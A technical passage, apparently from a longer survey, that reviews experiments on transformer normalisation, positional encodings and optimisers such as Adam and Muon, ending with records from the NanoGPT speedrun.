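where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in one token's vector, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and *g* and *b* are learned. RMSNorm, which most current language models use, leaves out μ and *b* and divides by the root mean square. Before the learned scaling, LayerNorm turns (1, 3, 5, 7) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53).

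The choice between them seems to matter little. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) found that their losses differed by at most 0.7 per cent in models with 64 million parameters.

Placement matters more. If F is an attention or feed-forward layer, the two usual arrangements are:

| Placement | Update |
|---|---|
| After the addition (Post-LN) | x′ = Norm(x + F(x)) |
| Before the layer (Pre-LN) | x′ = x + F(Norm(x)) |

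With Post-LN, the skip connection passes through every normalisation. Suppose *x* and F(x) have the same length and point in unrelated directions. Their sum is √2 times as long as either, so normalisation divides both parts by √2. After 48 such layers, the embedding's contribution has shrunk by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million, and gradients returning along the same path shrink too. He and Hofmann attribute Pre-LN's greater popularity to Post-LN's poor stability in deep models.

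Pre-LN leaves the skip connection untouched, but nothing stops the running vector from growing. In the earlier example, the 48th layer adds a vector of length 1 to one that is already about 7 long, so that layer has much less effect than the first. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this growth can make deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged, which wastes their computation.

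Several designs are meant to limit the growth. Peri-LN normalises each layer's output as well as its input, and LayerNorm Scaling shrinks the normalised vectors more in deeper layers. Another variant, *SpanNorm* (2026), scored 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than Pre-LN on language tests, in models with 740 million to 5 billion parameters.

Many models also normalise queries and keys. Doubling the length of both quadruples the attention scores, and very large scores put nearly all of the weight on one token. If the model divides each query and key by its root mean square, a vector of 64 numbers always has length 8, before any learned scaling. The dot product of two such vectors lies between −64 and 64, and dividing it by √64 gives a score between −8 and 8.

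Query-key normalisation kept scores under control in Xue and colleagues' larger self-scored model, and Ndubuaku and colleagues needed it for their attention-only models. He and Hofmann note that it also made training more stable in ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter image model.

### Replacing normalisation with a fixed curve

Normalisation has to compute a new size for every token's vector. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

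DyT(x) = g ⊙ tanh(αx) + b

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The layer multiplies every number in every token's vector by a single trainable α before applying tanh. With α = 0.5, an input of 0.2 gives 0.10, an input of 2 gives 0.76, and inputs of 10 and 100 both give almost exactly 1.

The idea came from plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained image and speech models. Each token's points lie on a straight line, but the line is flatter for tokens with larger vectors, and together the lines form an S-shape. About 99 per cent of the points lie in the nearly straight part of the S, and LayerNorm squashes the largest values.

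Zhu and colleagues trained language models in the style of Llama on 200 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Training loss with RMSNorm (nats) | Training loss with DyT (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Average scores on 15 language tests were identical with DyT and with normalisation at every model size. The 7-billion-parameter model also took 8 per cent less time per training step with DyT. The matching scores are the strongest evidence that a large transformer can train without normalisation, though Zhu and colleagues had to add a learned scaling factor after the language models' embeddings and tune the starting value of α, which had to be smaller in wider models. For layers outside attention, the best value fell from 0.2 at 7 billion parameters to 0.05 at 70 billion.

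DyT still controls the size of the signal. In image models, Zhu and colleagues found that α followed the inverse of the inputs' standard deviation during training, so it acted partly as a normaliser for the whole layer. When they kept α but removed the tanh, training failed.

A successor, Derf, uses the function erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped curve and *s* is a learned shift. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* after comparing many curves on image models, where it did better than LayerNorm. Their only language test was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Its validation loss was 2.94 nats with both Derf and LayerNorm, and 2.97 with DyT. The model fit its training data best with LayerNorm (a loss of 2.948, against 2.970 for Derf and 2.982 for DyT).

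### Where the fixed curves fail

Tests in 2026 have been less favourable. Byun and colleagues trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a typical ratio for efficient training, and tuned the settings for each method:

| Method | Loss at 374 million parameters (nats) | Loss at 1 billion parameters (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | 3.216 | 2.877 |
| Peri-LN | 3.219 | 2.884 |
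| LayerNorm Scaling | 3.229 | 2.848 |
| DyT | 3.299 | 2.894 |
| Bounded tanh (BHyT) | 3.207 | 2.802 |

DyT's loss was 0.08 nats higher than RMSNorm's in the smaller model and 0.02 higher in the larger one. BHyT, which Byun and colleagues propose, had the lowest loss. Like DyT, it applies tanh, but it first divides the input by its measured size. With the constants they suggest, it computes tanh(0.1 · x/RMS(x)), which for typical inputs is almost equal to a tenth of RMSNorm's output. BHyT is therefore closer to normalisation with a limit on extreme values than to a replacement for normalisation. It saves time by measuring the size only once per block and estimating it for the second layer. Each loss comes from a single training run, and in a shorter run BHyT's lead over RMSNorm was only 0.013 nats.

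A much larger gap appears in Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, which compares the methods under two optimisers. AdamW is a common version of Adam. Muon is a newer optimiser that gives the update to each weight matrix a fixed overall size. The models had a billion parameters and trained on about a billion tokens, with three runs for each combination:

| | Loss with AdamW (nats) | Loss with Muon (nats) |
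|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

Switching to Muon improved the RMSNorm model by 0.56 nats but made the Derf model worse. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast, which pushed Derf's inputs onto the flat parts of its curve. Late in training, 83 per cent of the values in one deep layer were within 1 per cent of −1 or 1, compared with 10 per cent under AdamW. Training never crashed, and Derf was only 0.13 nats behind after 100 steps, so a short trial would have missed most of the problem.

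The gaps of about 0.3 nats under AdamW look inconsistent with the gaps of 0.01 or less that Zhu and colleagues found. Abouzeid's models were trained on 200 times fewer tokens, and a method that starts slowly may catch up later. They also used default values of α, although Zhu and colleagues had found that higher starting values worked best for DyT in models of this width. Settings alone can account for much of Derf's gap under Muon, since lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced it from 0.97 nats to 0.19.

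Verma tested DyT in GPT-2-style models on very small datasets. The table gives the change in validation loss compared with LayerNorm, so negative numbers favour DyT:

| Parameters | 1 million training tokens | 118 million training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | −27.3% | +18.8% |
| 124 million | −9.6% | +12.8% |
| 354 million | +4.3% | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.1% | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | +1.7% | +27.9% |

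Trained on a million tokens, the smallest LayerNorm model memorised them and did badly on new text. DyT's flat regions limited how much the model could memorise, which helped. With more data, the same limit made results worse (the 18.8 per cent corresponds to 0.68 nats). All of these runs used fewer than two tokens per parameter, so they are weak evidence about a fully trained model.

The failures on Llama-style models, a newer design, are more worrying because two of six DyT runs got stuck near their starting loss. Verma traced the problem to SwiGLU. All three runs that used a GELU feed-forward layer instead trained normally. Multiplying SwiGLU's two branches may produce values large enough to fall on the flat parts of the tanh curve. Zhu and colleagues' results show that DyT can work in Llama-style models, but it seems to leave less room for error there.

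### Does it have to be normalisation?

A model may need normalisation during training but not afterwards. If every token's vector had a root mean square of 5 at some layer, RMSNorm would divide by 5, and an engineer could divide the next weight matrix by 5 instead. In a real model the size varies between tokens, so removing normalisation changes the output, but further training might correct this. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Heimersheim (2024) that gradually removes LayerNorm from a trained network, with fine-tuning after each removal. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) also used fine-tuning to replace LayerNorm with DyT in a model with only 216,000 parameters, because DyT made the layers easier to analyse.

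*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) tests phasing normalisation out during training. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing it from every block hardly changed the course of training, as long as the final normalisation before the prediction stayed. Removing that one too changed the size of the gradients throughout the model. Adding a loss term that kept the output near a target size largely reversed this change.

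Simply leaving normalisation out from the start works much less well. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) compared five kinds of normalisation with none in models of up to 350 million parameters, and training diverged significantly more often without normalisation.

The successful replacements all limit the size of the signal. Chen and colleagues found that an image model failed to train when a linear function replaced normalisation, but limiting the function's output to between −1 and 1 gave 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 for LayerNorm. He and Hofmann's models without normalisation began training with small feed-forward outputs and with attention layers that left their input unchanged.

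Limiting the signal may not be enough for the best results, though, because measuring its size seems to help beyond preventing extreme values. Abouzeid compressed Derf's inputs so that none reached the flat parts of the curve, which closed about half of the gap to RMSNorm under Muon. Dividing most of the input by a running estimate of its typical size, updated once per training step, closed 84 per cent of the gap.

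A transformer thus needs some way to control the size of its signals during training, but not necessarily normalisation. Normalisation's main advantage is that it adjusts automatically when the weights grow or the optimiser changes, whereas a fixed curve has to be matched to the model in advance. To find good starting values of α, Zhu and colleagues trained their language models on 30 billion tokens in each trial, more than the 23 billion that Zhao and colleagues used for a complete training run.

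## Does the model need to be told the order of the tokens?

Attention by itself treats a text as an unordered collection of tokens, so it needs some signal of their positions. Microgpt adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and Llama-style models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

### Attention by itself ignores order

Suppose a text consists of two tokens, *a* with the vector (1, 0) and *b* with the vector (0, 1). There is no mask, so each token can attend to both, and queries, keys and values all equal the vectors. Token *a* has a score of 0.71 with itself and 0 with *b*. This gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and an output of

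0.67 · (1, 0) + 0.33 · (0, 1) = (0.67, 0.33).

Reversing the text to "b a" only changes the order in which the program adds the two terms, so *a* gets the same output. Adding more layers wouldn't change this, because feed-forward layers, normalisation and skip connections process each token separately. A model built only from these parts would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

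Models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, have no causal mask because they use the text on both sides of a gap. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a model of this type without position encodings, and its perplexity was 147. With learned position vectors, the perplexity was 4.1, which is 3.6 nats lower in loss. Some signal of position is therefore essential for these models.

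### How the causal mask reveals position

A model that predicts the next token does have a mask, and the mask makes order matter. In the two-token example, whichever token comes first can now attend only to itself:

| Text | Output for *a* | Output for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| a b | (1, 0) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| b a | (0.67, 0.33) | (0, 1) |

One attention layer isn't enough to make use of this, because the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it, as in the earlier three-token example. But the layer's outputs for those earlier tokens do depend on their order, so a second attention layer can make the last token's output depend on it too.

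The mask also lets a model compute each token's position. Suppose every text begins with a start marker, and one coordinate of the value vectors is 1 for the marker and 0 for all other tokens. If a head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, the average of this coordinate is 1 at the marker, 1/2 at the next token, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A feed-forward layer can convert the fraction into a position.

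*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that the first layer of a causal transformer can recover every token's position without a positional encoding, and that later layers can use these positions to make attention scores depend on distance. For example, if the query at position *i* includes the numbers (−*i*, 1) and the key at position *j* includes (1, *j*), they add *j* − *i* to the dot product, which lowers the scores of distant tokens.

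The counting gets less precise as the text gets longer. The fractions 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by only 0.1 per cent, too little for bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, to represent. Haviv and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and no position encodings. They trained small networks to guess a token's position from its vector at each layer. The guesses were no better than chance at first, but by the middle of the model they were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position vectors. The guesses were more accurate near the start of a text than later in it.

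The model also used token order to make predictions. Shuffling the tokens before the one being predicted raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11 (apparently in bits, so about 2.8 to 7.6 nats).

### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, supplies distances directly, so the model doesn't have to learn to compute them. In a head with only two numbers per query and key, the program rotates the query at position *i* by an angle *iθ* and the key at position *j* by *jθ*, where θ is fixed. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If the query originally points in direction φ and the key in direction ψ, their dot product after rotation is

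|q| |k| cos((φ + iθ) − (ψ + jθ)) = |q| |k| cos(φ − ψ + (i − j)θ).

The result depends on the positions only through i − j. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) derives this with complex numbers, where rotating a vector means multiplying it by a number of length 1.

For example, let θ be 30 degrees, and let the query and key both be (1, 0) before rotation. At positions 5 and 3 their dot product is cos 60°, or 0.5, and at positions 105 and 103 it is also 0.5. But at a distance of 12 tokens the rotation completes a full circle, so the dot product is the same as at distance 0.

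Real heads avoid this ambiguity by rotating different pairs of numbers at different speeds, which adds no parameters. A head 64 numbers wide has 32 pairs, and the usual formula rotates pair *m*, counting from 0 to 31, by 10,000^(−m/32) radians per token. The fastest pair completes a circle about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000.

### Training without position encodings

Haviv and colleagues trained next-token models of four sizes on texts of 1,024 tokens, with and without position encodings. They compared three encodings: learned position vectors, the fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer, and ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. The table shows how much higher the loss was without any encoding, in nats:

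| Parameters | Compared with learned vectors | Compared with sine and cosine vectors | Compared with ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.105 |
| 350 million | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.074 |
| 760 million | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

Leaving out position vectors like microgpt's made almost no difference. ALiBi was clearly better than no encoding, though its advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.3 billion parameters, its advantage increased with the length of the text, from 0.022 nats at 256 tokens to 0.065 nats at 2,048, as one might expect if counting using the mask works less well on longer texts.

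This experiment didn't include rotary encoding, and later comparisons between rotary encoding and no encoding disagree. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on computer code and found similar perplexities with rotary encoding, with ALiBi and without any encoding. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text. The model without encodings had a higher loss throughout training.

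### Texts longer than those in training

Position encodings can hurt a model's performance on texts longer than any it saw in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying words, adding numbers and sorting. On most tasks, all the models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On longer examples, typically up to twice as long, models without encodings ranked best overall, while models with rotary encoding or sine and cosine vectors did poorly. In larger models trained on code, perplexity with rotary encoding rose sharply beyond the training length of 1,024 tokens. Without encodings, perplexity remained stable until almost twice that length.

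Rotary encoding fails here because of its slow rotations. In a head 64 numbers wide, 14 of the 32 pairs don't complete a full circle within 1,024 tokens, so a longer text produces angles that never occurred in training. Developers usually fix this by slowing those rotations down, and doubling the length requires the slowest pairs to turn half as fast. Gelberg and colleagues point out that heads use the slow pairs mainly to match tokens by content, so the change makes it harder for the model to find a particular token far back in the text.

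Perplexity can stay low despite this failure, because most tokens are predictable from recent text. With YaRN, a popular rescaling method, perplexity stayed level on texts up to twice the training length, but the model couldn't retrieve information from far back. It did about as well as a model that received only the most recent part of the text. Developers therefore normally train the model further on long texts after rescaling.

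### Removing the encodings after training

Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens using rotary encoding, then removed the encoding from every layer and trained the model on another 2 billion tokens at the same text length. Its final perplexity matched that of a model that kept rotary encoding for all 16 billion tokens, and was lower than that of a model that never had it.

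They then tested retrieval on texts twice as long as those in training. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Model | Items for several keys | Item for one key among many | All items for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary encoding, rescaled with NTK | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| Rotary encoding, rescaled with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
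| Rotary encoding, removed late in training | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

Removing the encoding gave the best result on each task, although all the models still failed more often than they succeeded.

The method also worked on models that other developers had trained. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, was first trained on 600 billion tokens and regained over 95 per cent of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of retraining. On a simple retrieval test with long texts, it scored 75 per cent without rotary encoding and 48 per cent with YaRN. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 26.1 on three long-text tests without rotary encoding and 21.9 with the best rescaling method. These comparisons are less even than the first one, because the altered models got between 20 and 120 billion tokens of extra training while the rescaled ones got none, and the small SmolLM also gained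 query-key normalisation.

Gelberg and colleagues explain why the encodings help early in training. A new model's token embeddings are all small and similar, so without encodings its attention scores are nearly equal and every head computes close to a plain average. Averaging can't make the tokens' vectors more different, so later layers also receive similar vectors. As a result, the gradients that would train a head to attend to a particular position, such as the previous token, are weak.

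The extreme case is a text that repeats one token, such as "ha ha ha ha", with no start marker. Without position encodings, every position gets the same vector in every layer, and the gradients for the query and key matrices are exactly zero. With rotary encoding, the attention scores still vary with distance, so these matrices can learn. Gelberg and colleagues measured the gradients in new models and found that the gradients that would teach a head to attend to the current or previous token were much larger with rotary encoding, especially in deeper layers.

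Position encodings in a causal model therefore seem to reduce training computation by a constant factor. Without them, the model can still represent order and gradient descent still finds good parameters, though apparently more slowly. If position encodings improved the scaling exponent, their benefit should shrink less as models grow than it did in the experiments by Haviv and colleagues. But those experiments only covered models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, trained on short texts.

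### Leaving them out of some layers

Many recent models use position encodings in some layers and not in others. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025) studied this design. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compared such designs in models with 376 million to a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. Models that combined full-attention layers with and without rotary encoding had a lower training loss and did better on long texts than models that used it everywhere.

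In a related test, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of heads without position encodings. The model usually worked best when one in four heads had none, and a larger share made it worse on texts longer than those in training. Leaving rotary encoding out of the full-attention layers also helped when the other layers used linear or sliding-window attention, as it did in Moonshot's KDA hybrid.

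*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how layers without encodings get information about distance in these models. Suppose a sliding-window layer averages the latest 128 tokens. The averages for two tokens 10 positions apart share 118 of their 128 terms, so their vectors have a similarity of about 0.92, wherever the tokens are in the text. The averages for tokens further apart are less similar, and a later full-attention layer can use this to favour nearby tokens. If the first layer instead averages all the earlier tokens, the averages for two tokens 10 positions apart near position 1,000 have a similarity of 0.995, which is much harder to distinguish from 1.

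Their experiments with models of 120 and 350 million parameters support this. The similarity between nearby tokens was present before training and grew stronger during it, and smaller windows gave a lower loss. When the sliding-window layers had no rotary encoding either, models with large windows performed very badly. Haviv and colleagues did not see this problem in the models they trained without encodings, possibly because their texts were shorter.

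SmolLM3 leaves out rotary encoding in every fourth layer, according to Raschka, and Qwen3-Next rotates only part of each query and key. Kimi K3 has no position encodings in any layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that did this. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, K3 gets its information about order from its KDA layers, where older entries in the memory fade. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the memory, then after "a b" the entry for *a* has a strength of 0.9 and the entry for *b* has a strength of 1. After "b a", the strengths are reversed. Since most of K3's layers are KDA layers, its success doesn't show that a model of that size could learn word order from the causal mask alone.

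## How much depends on the optimiser and its settings?

A finished model doesn't contain its optimiser, so no optimiser can be essential for representing language. But the optimiser affects whether training finds good parameters and how much computation training takes. Badly chosen settings can also distort an ablation, so that a harmless change seems to hurt the model or a useful part seems unnecessary.

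### What an optimiser does with a gradient

Let *g* be the gradient for one parameter *w*, averaged over a batch, which is the set of texts that the program processes before each update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes

w ← w − η g

where η is the learning rate. Most versions add momentum, which replaces *g* with a running average of recent gradients:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradients and divides by its square root:

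v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where *t* is the number of steps so far. These divisions correct for both averages starting at zero. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calls AdamW the standard optimiser for pretraining.

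Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.01. SGD moves the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by η at every step. If a gradient alternates between 1 and −1, *m* stays near zero and *v* near 1, so with β₁ = 0.9 Adam's steps shrink to about 5 per cent of η.

Adam handles each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix W at once. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's gradients, which can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V contain perpendicular directions, and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which M stretches those directions. Muon sets every singular value to about 1:

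W ← W − η UVᵀ

For example, if a matrix's gradient is ( 2 1 ; 1 2 ), the optimisers' first updates are proportional to these matrices:

| Optimiser | Update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | ( 2 1 ; 1 2 ) | 3 and 1 |
| Adam | ( 1 1 ; 1 1 ) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | ( 1 0 ; 0 1 ) | 1 and 1 |

Adam's update has no effect on the layer's output for the input (1, −1). Muon's update has an equally large effect in every direction.

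Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with matrix multiplications. It scales M down to a standard size, calls the result X, and usually repeats the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315. Each step turns a singular value *s* into *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵, so a value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, then 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the documentation for the project that produced Muon, the values end up between about 0.68 and 1.13, and this spread hardly matters.

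Each step of Muon's orthogonalisation needs three matrix multiplications. For a square matrix of width *d*, five steps take 30*d*³ FLOPs, while training that matrix on a batch of *B* tokens takes 6*d*²*B*. Muon therefore increases the compute by a fraction of 5*d*/*B*, or about 2 per cent for a width of 2,048 and a batch of 500,000 tokens. Developers normally use Muon only for the matrices in attention and feed-forward layers, and AdamW for everything else.

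### Did transformers ever need Adam?

Researchers trained transformer language models with Adam from the start, and some reported that SGD couldn't train them at all. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reviews the explanations. One is that gradients from text are unusually noisy, with occasional extreme values that disrupt SGD. Another is that SGD learns rare tokens too slowly, because they contribute little to the average gradient. A third is that different parts of a transformer need steps of very different sizes.

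They then looked for conditions under which SGD works. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. With batches of 64 texts, SGD with momentum matched Adam. The gap grew with batch size, and with 1,024 texts SGD did much worse than Adam. This counts against gradient noise as the main explanation for Adam's advantage, because small batches have the noisiest gradients.

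Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of tokens. Adam compensates by making more progress in each step, but SGD hardly does. When Srećković and colleagues allowed more steps, the gap between them narrowed. With batches of about 16,000 tokens, SGD even did better than Adam in models with 410 million and one billion parameters. These results fit the trouble Gundlach and colleagues had with SGD at larger batch sizes.

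Gradient descent can therefore find good parameters for a transformer without Adam, at least up to a billion parameters. But small batches make poor use of parallel hardware, and the billion-parameter run took 850,000 steps and five days. NVIDIA's standard batch in the experiments described below has 25 million tokens, about 1,500 times as many as the batch in that run. At that size, Adam's advantage over SGD would probably be very large.

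### Claimed and measured speed-ups

Many papers claim that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. It measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the new optimiser used. The largest speed-up was 1.4, in models with about 0.1 billion parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon, one of the alternatives, had a speed-up of only about 1.1, and it averaged 66.98 on ten language tests, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

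Much of the difference between claimed and measured gains comes from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had used a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, raising that rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as was claimed for most of the new optimisers. Using the same settings for every optimiser is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for the Lion optimiser.

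Comparing optimisers before training ends can also mislead. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as this happens. Short runs like those in Abouzeid's comparison of Muon and AdamW are therefore weak evidence of the gap between the two optimisers after full training.

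### Settings that depend on width

The decline from 1.4 to 1.1 might mean that Muon helps little in large models, or only that its settings were worse there. Each number in a layer's output is a sum of *d* products, where *d* is the width of the layer's input. If the inputs are typically of size 1 and the weights start out random with typical size σ, many of the products cancel, and the sum is typically of size σ√*d*. Starting with σ = 1/√*d* keeps the output's typical size near 1 at any width.

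Adam moves each weight by about η in the direction that affects the output most, rather than at random, so in a layer of width *d* the changes add up to about η*d*. To keep this total constant as the width grows, the learning rate must be proportional to 1/*d*, so a rate of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.0005 at a width of 2,048. Muon already limits how much an update can stretch any input, so its rate for square matrices can stay the same at every width. Rules of this kind, known as the maximal update parameterisation or μP, let developers tune a small model and use the same settings, rescaled where needed, for a larger one.

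*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied these rules to Muon and AdamW, and made weight decay proportional to 1/*d*. AdamW then needed about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the learning rates and weight decay didn't change with width, Muon's advantage shrank quickly as the models grew. When Muon's learning rate was scaled as 1/*d*, which is right for AdamW, the ratio fell below 1.1 in the largest model.

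Wen and colleagues predicted their settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models, and they report a full search at that size only for AdamW. Some of the decline they found may therefore come from Muon's settings. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues point out that, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in computation.

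Muon also seems to keep its advantage in much larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA models with up to 72 billion parameters. In a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on 3 trillion tokens with the same batch size. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics tests, against 79.7 with AdamW, and both versions averaged 62.2 on coding tests. Muon also worked better with larger batches. Khona and colleagues don't convert the difference in loss into a speed-up, so their results don't show whether the speed-up is closer to 1.1 or 1.4 times.

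In very small models, the time Muon's updates take can cancel its gains. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 18 and 34 million parameters. After the same number of tokens, Muon's test loss was 5 to 7 per cent lower than AdamW's. After the same amount of time, AdamW's was lower, because Muon's updates took more than half of its training time. Their batches had only 4,096 tokens, so for a square matrix as wide as their larger model, 384, the formula 5*d*/*B* gives 47 per cent extra computation. The basic version of Muon they used probably slowed training further.

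Several developers now use Muon for large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as examples, and Wen and colleagues mention that Kimi K2 used a variant.

### How an untuned baseline can reverse a result

The attention-only models described earlier show how much these choices can affect a comparison of architectures. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained their attention-only model and the standard model of equal size with both optimisers. These are the validation losses in nats after 5 billion tokens, where 1× is a learning rate of 0.02 for Muon and 0.0003 for AdamW:

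| Model and optimiser | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, Muon | 2.248 | **2.245** | 2.251 | – | – | – |
| Standard, Muon | 2.223 | 2.224 | **2.216** | 2.237 | – | – |
| Attention only, AdamW | 2.361 | 2.293 | **2.267** | 2.321 | – | – |
| Standard, AdamW | 2.305 | 2.254 | 2.230 | 2.219 | **2.199** | 2.216 |

When each model uses its best optimiser and settings, the standard model's loss is 0.046 nats lower than the attention-only model's (2.199 against 2.245). But suppose an experimenter who favours attention-only models tunes that model and trains it with Muon, while leaving the standard model on AdamW at the starting learning rate. The attention-only model's loss would then be 0.009 nats lower, and the experimenter would conclude that feed-forward layers are slightly harmful.

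Tuning the learning rate over a narrow range might not be enough. If Ndubuaku and colleagues had tried only learning-rate multipliers of 0.5×, 1× and 2× for the baseline, its best loss would have been 2.230, which would have hidden two-thirds of its real lead. They avoided this by increasing the rate until the loss began to rise.

Even when both models use the same optimiser and learning rate, the gap between them depends on the rate chosen. Under AdamW, the standard model leads the attention-only model by 0.037 nats at a 2× learning rate and by 0.102 nats at 4×, because the attention-only model tolerates high rates less well.

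The better optimiser also depends on the architecture. Muon's loss was 0.022 nats lower than AdamW's for the attention-only model but 0.017 nats higher for the standard one. After 30 billion tokens, with separately tuned learning rates, the two optimisers were within about 0.002 nats of each other for both models. The standard model's loss was still about 0.02 nats lower than the attention-only model's, so at that point the choice of optimiser mattered much less than the architecture.

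### Small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. Entrants start from a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. They may change almost anything except the stream of training tokens, so the records include no gains from better data.

Karpathy's starting code took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 77 successive records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes. The code was then 31 times as fast, an average improvement of less than 5 per cent per record. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a later record of 81.2 seconds, in which a learned gate on attention heads saved 0.6 seconds. In June 2026, Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) listed a time of 77.34 seconds.

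The project's log describes the changes in each of the first 21 records, which reduced the time to 2.93 minutes. It supports a rough breakdown:

| Main change | Records | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, such as squared ReLU, query-key normalisation and extra skip connections | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 18 | 2.5× |
| Length of the texts and how far back attention reaches | 12, 13 | 1.5× |
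| Muon and batch size | 3, 4, 21 | 1.4× |
| Systems code and number formats | 6, 7, 10 | 1.3× |
| Several kinds at once | 2, 11, 15, 16, 19, 20 | 2.0× |

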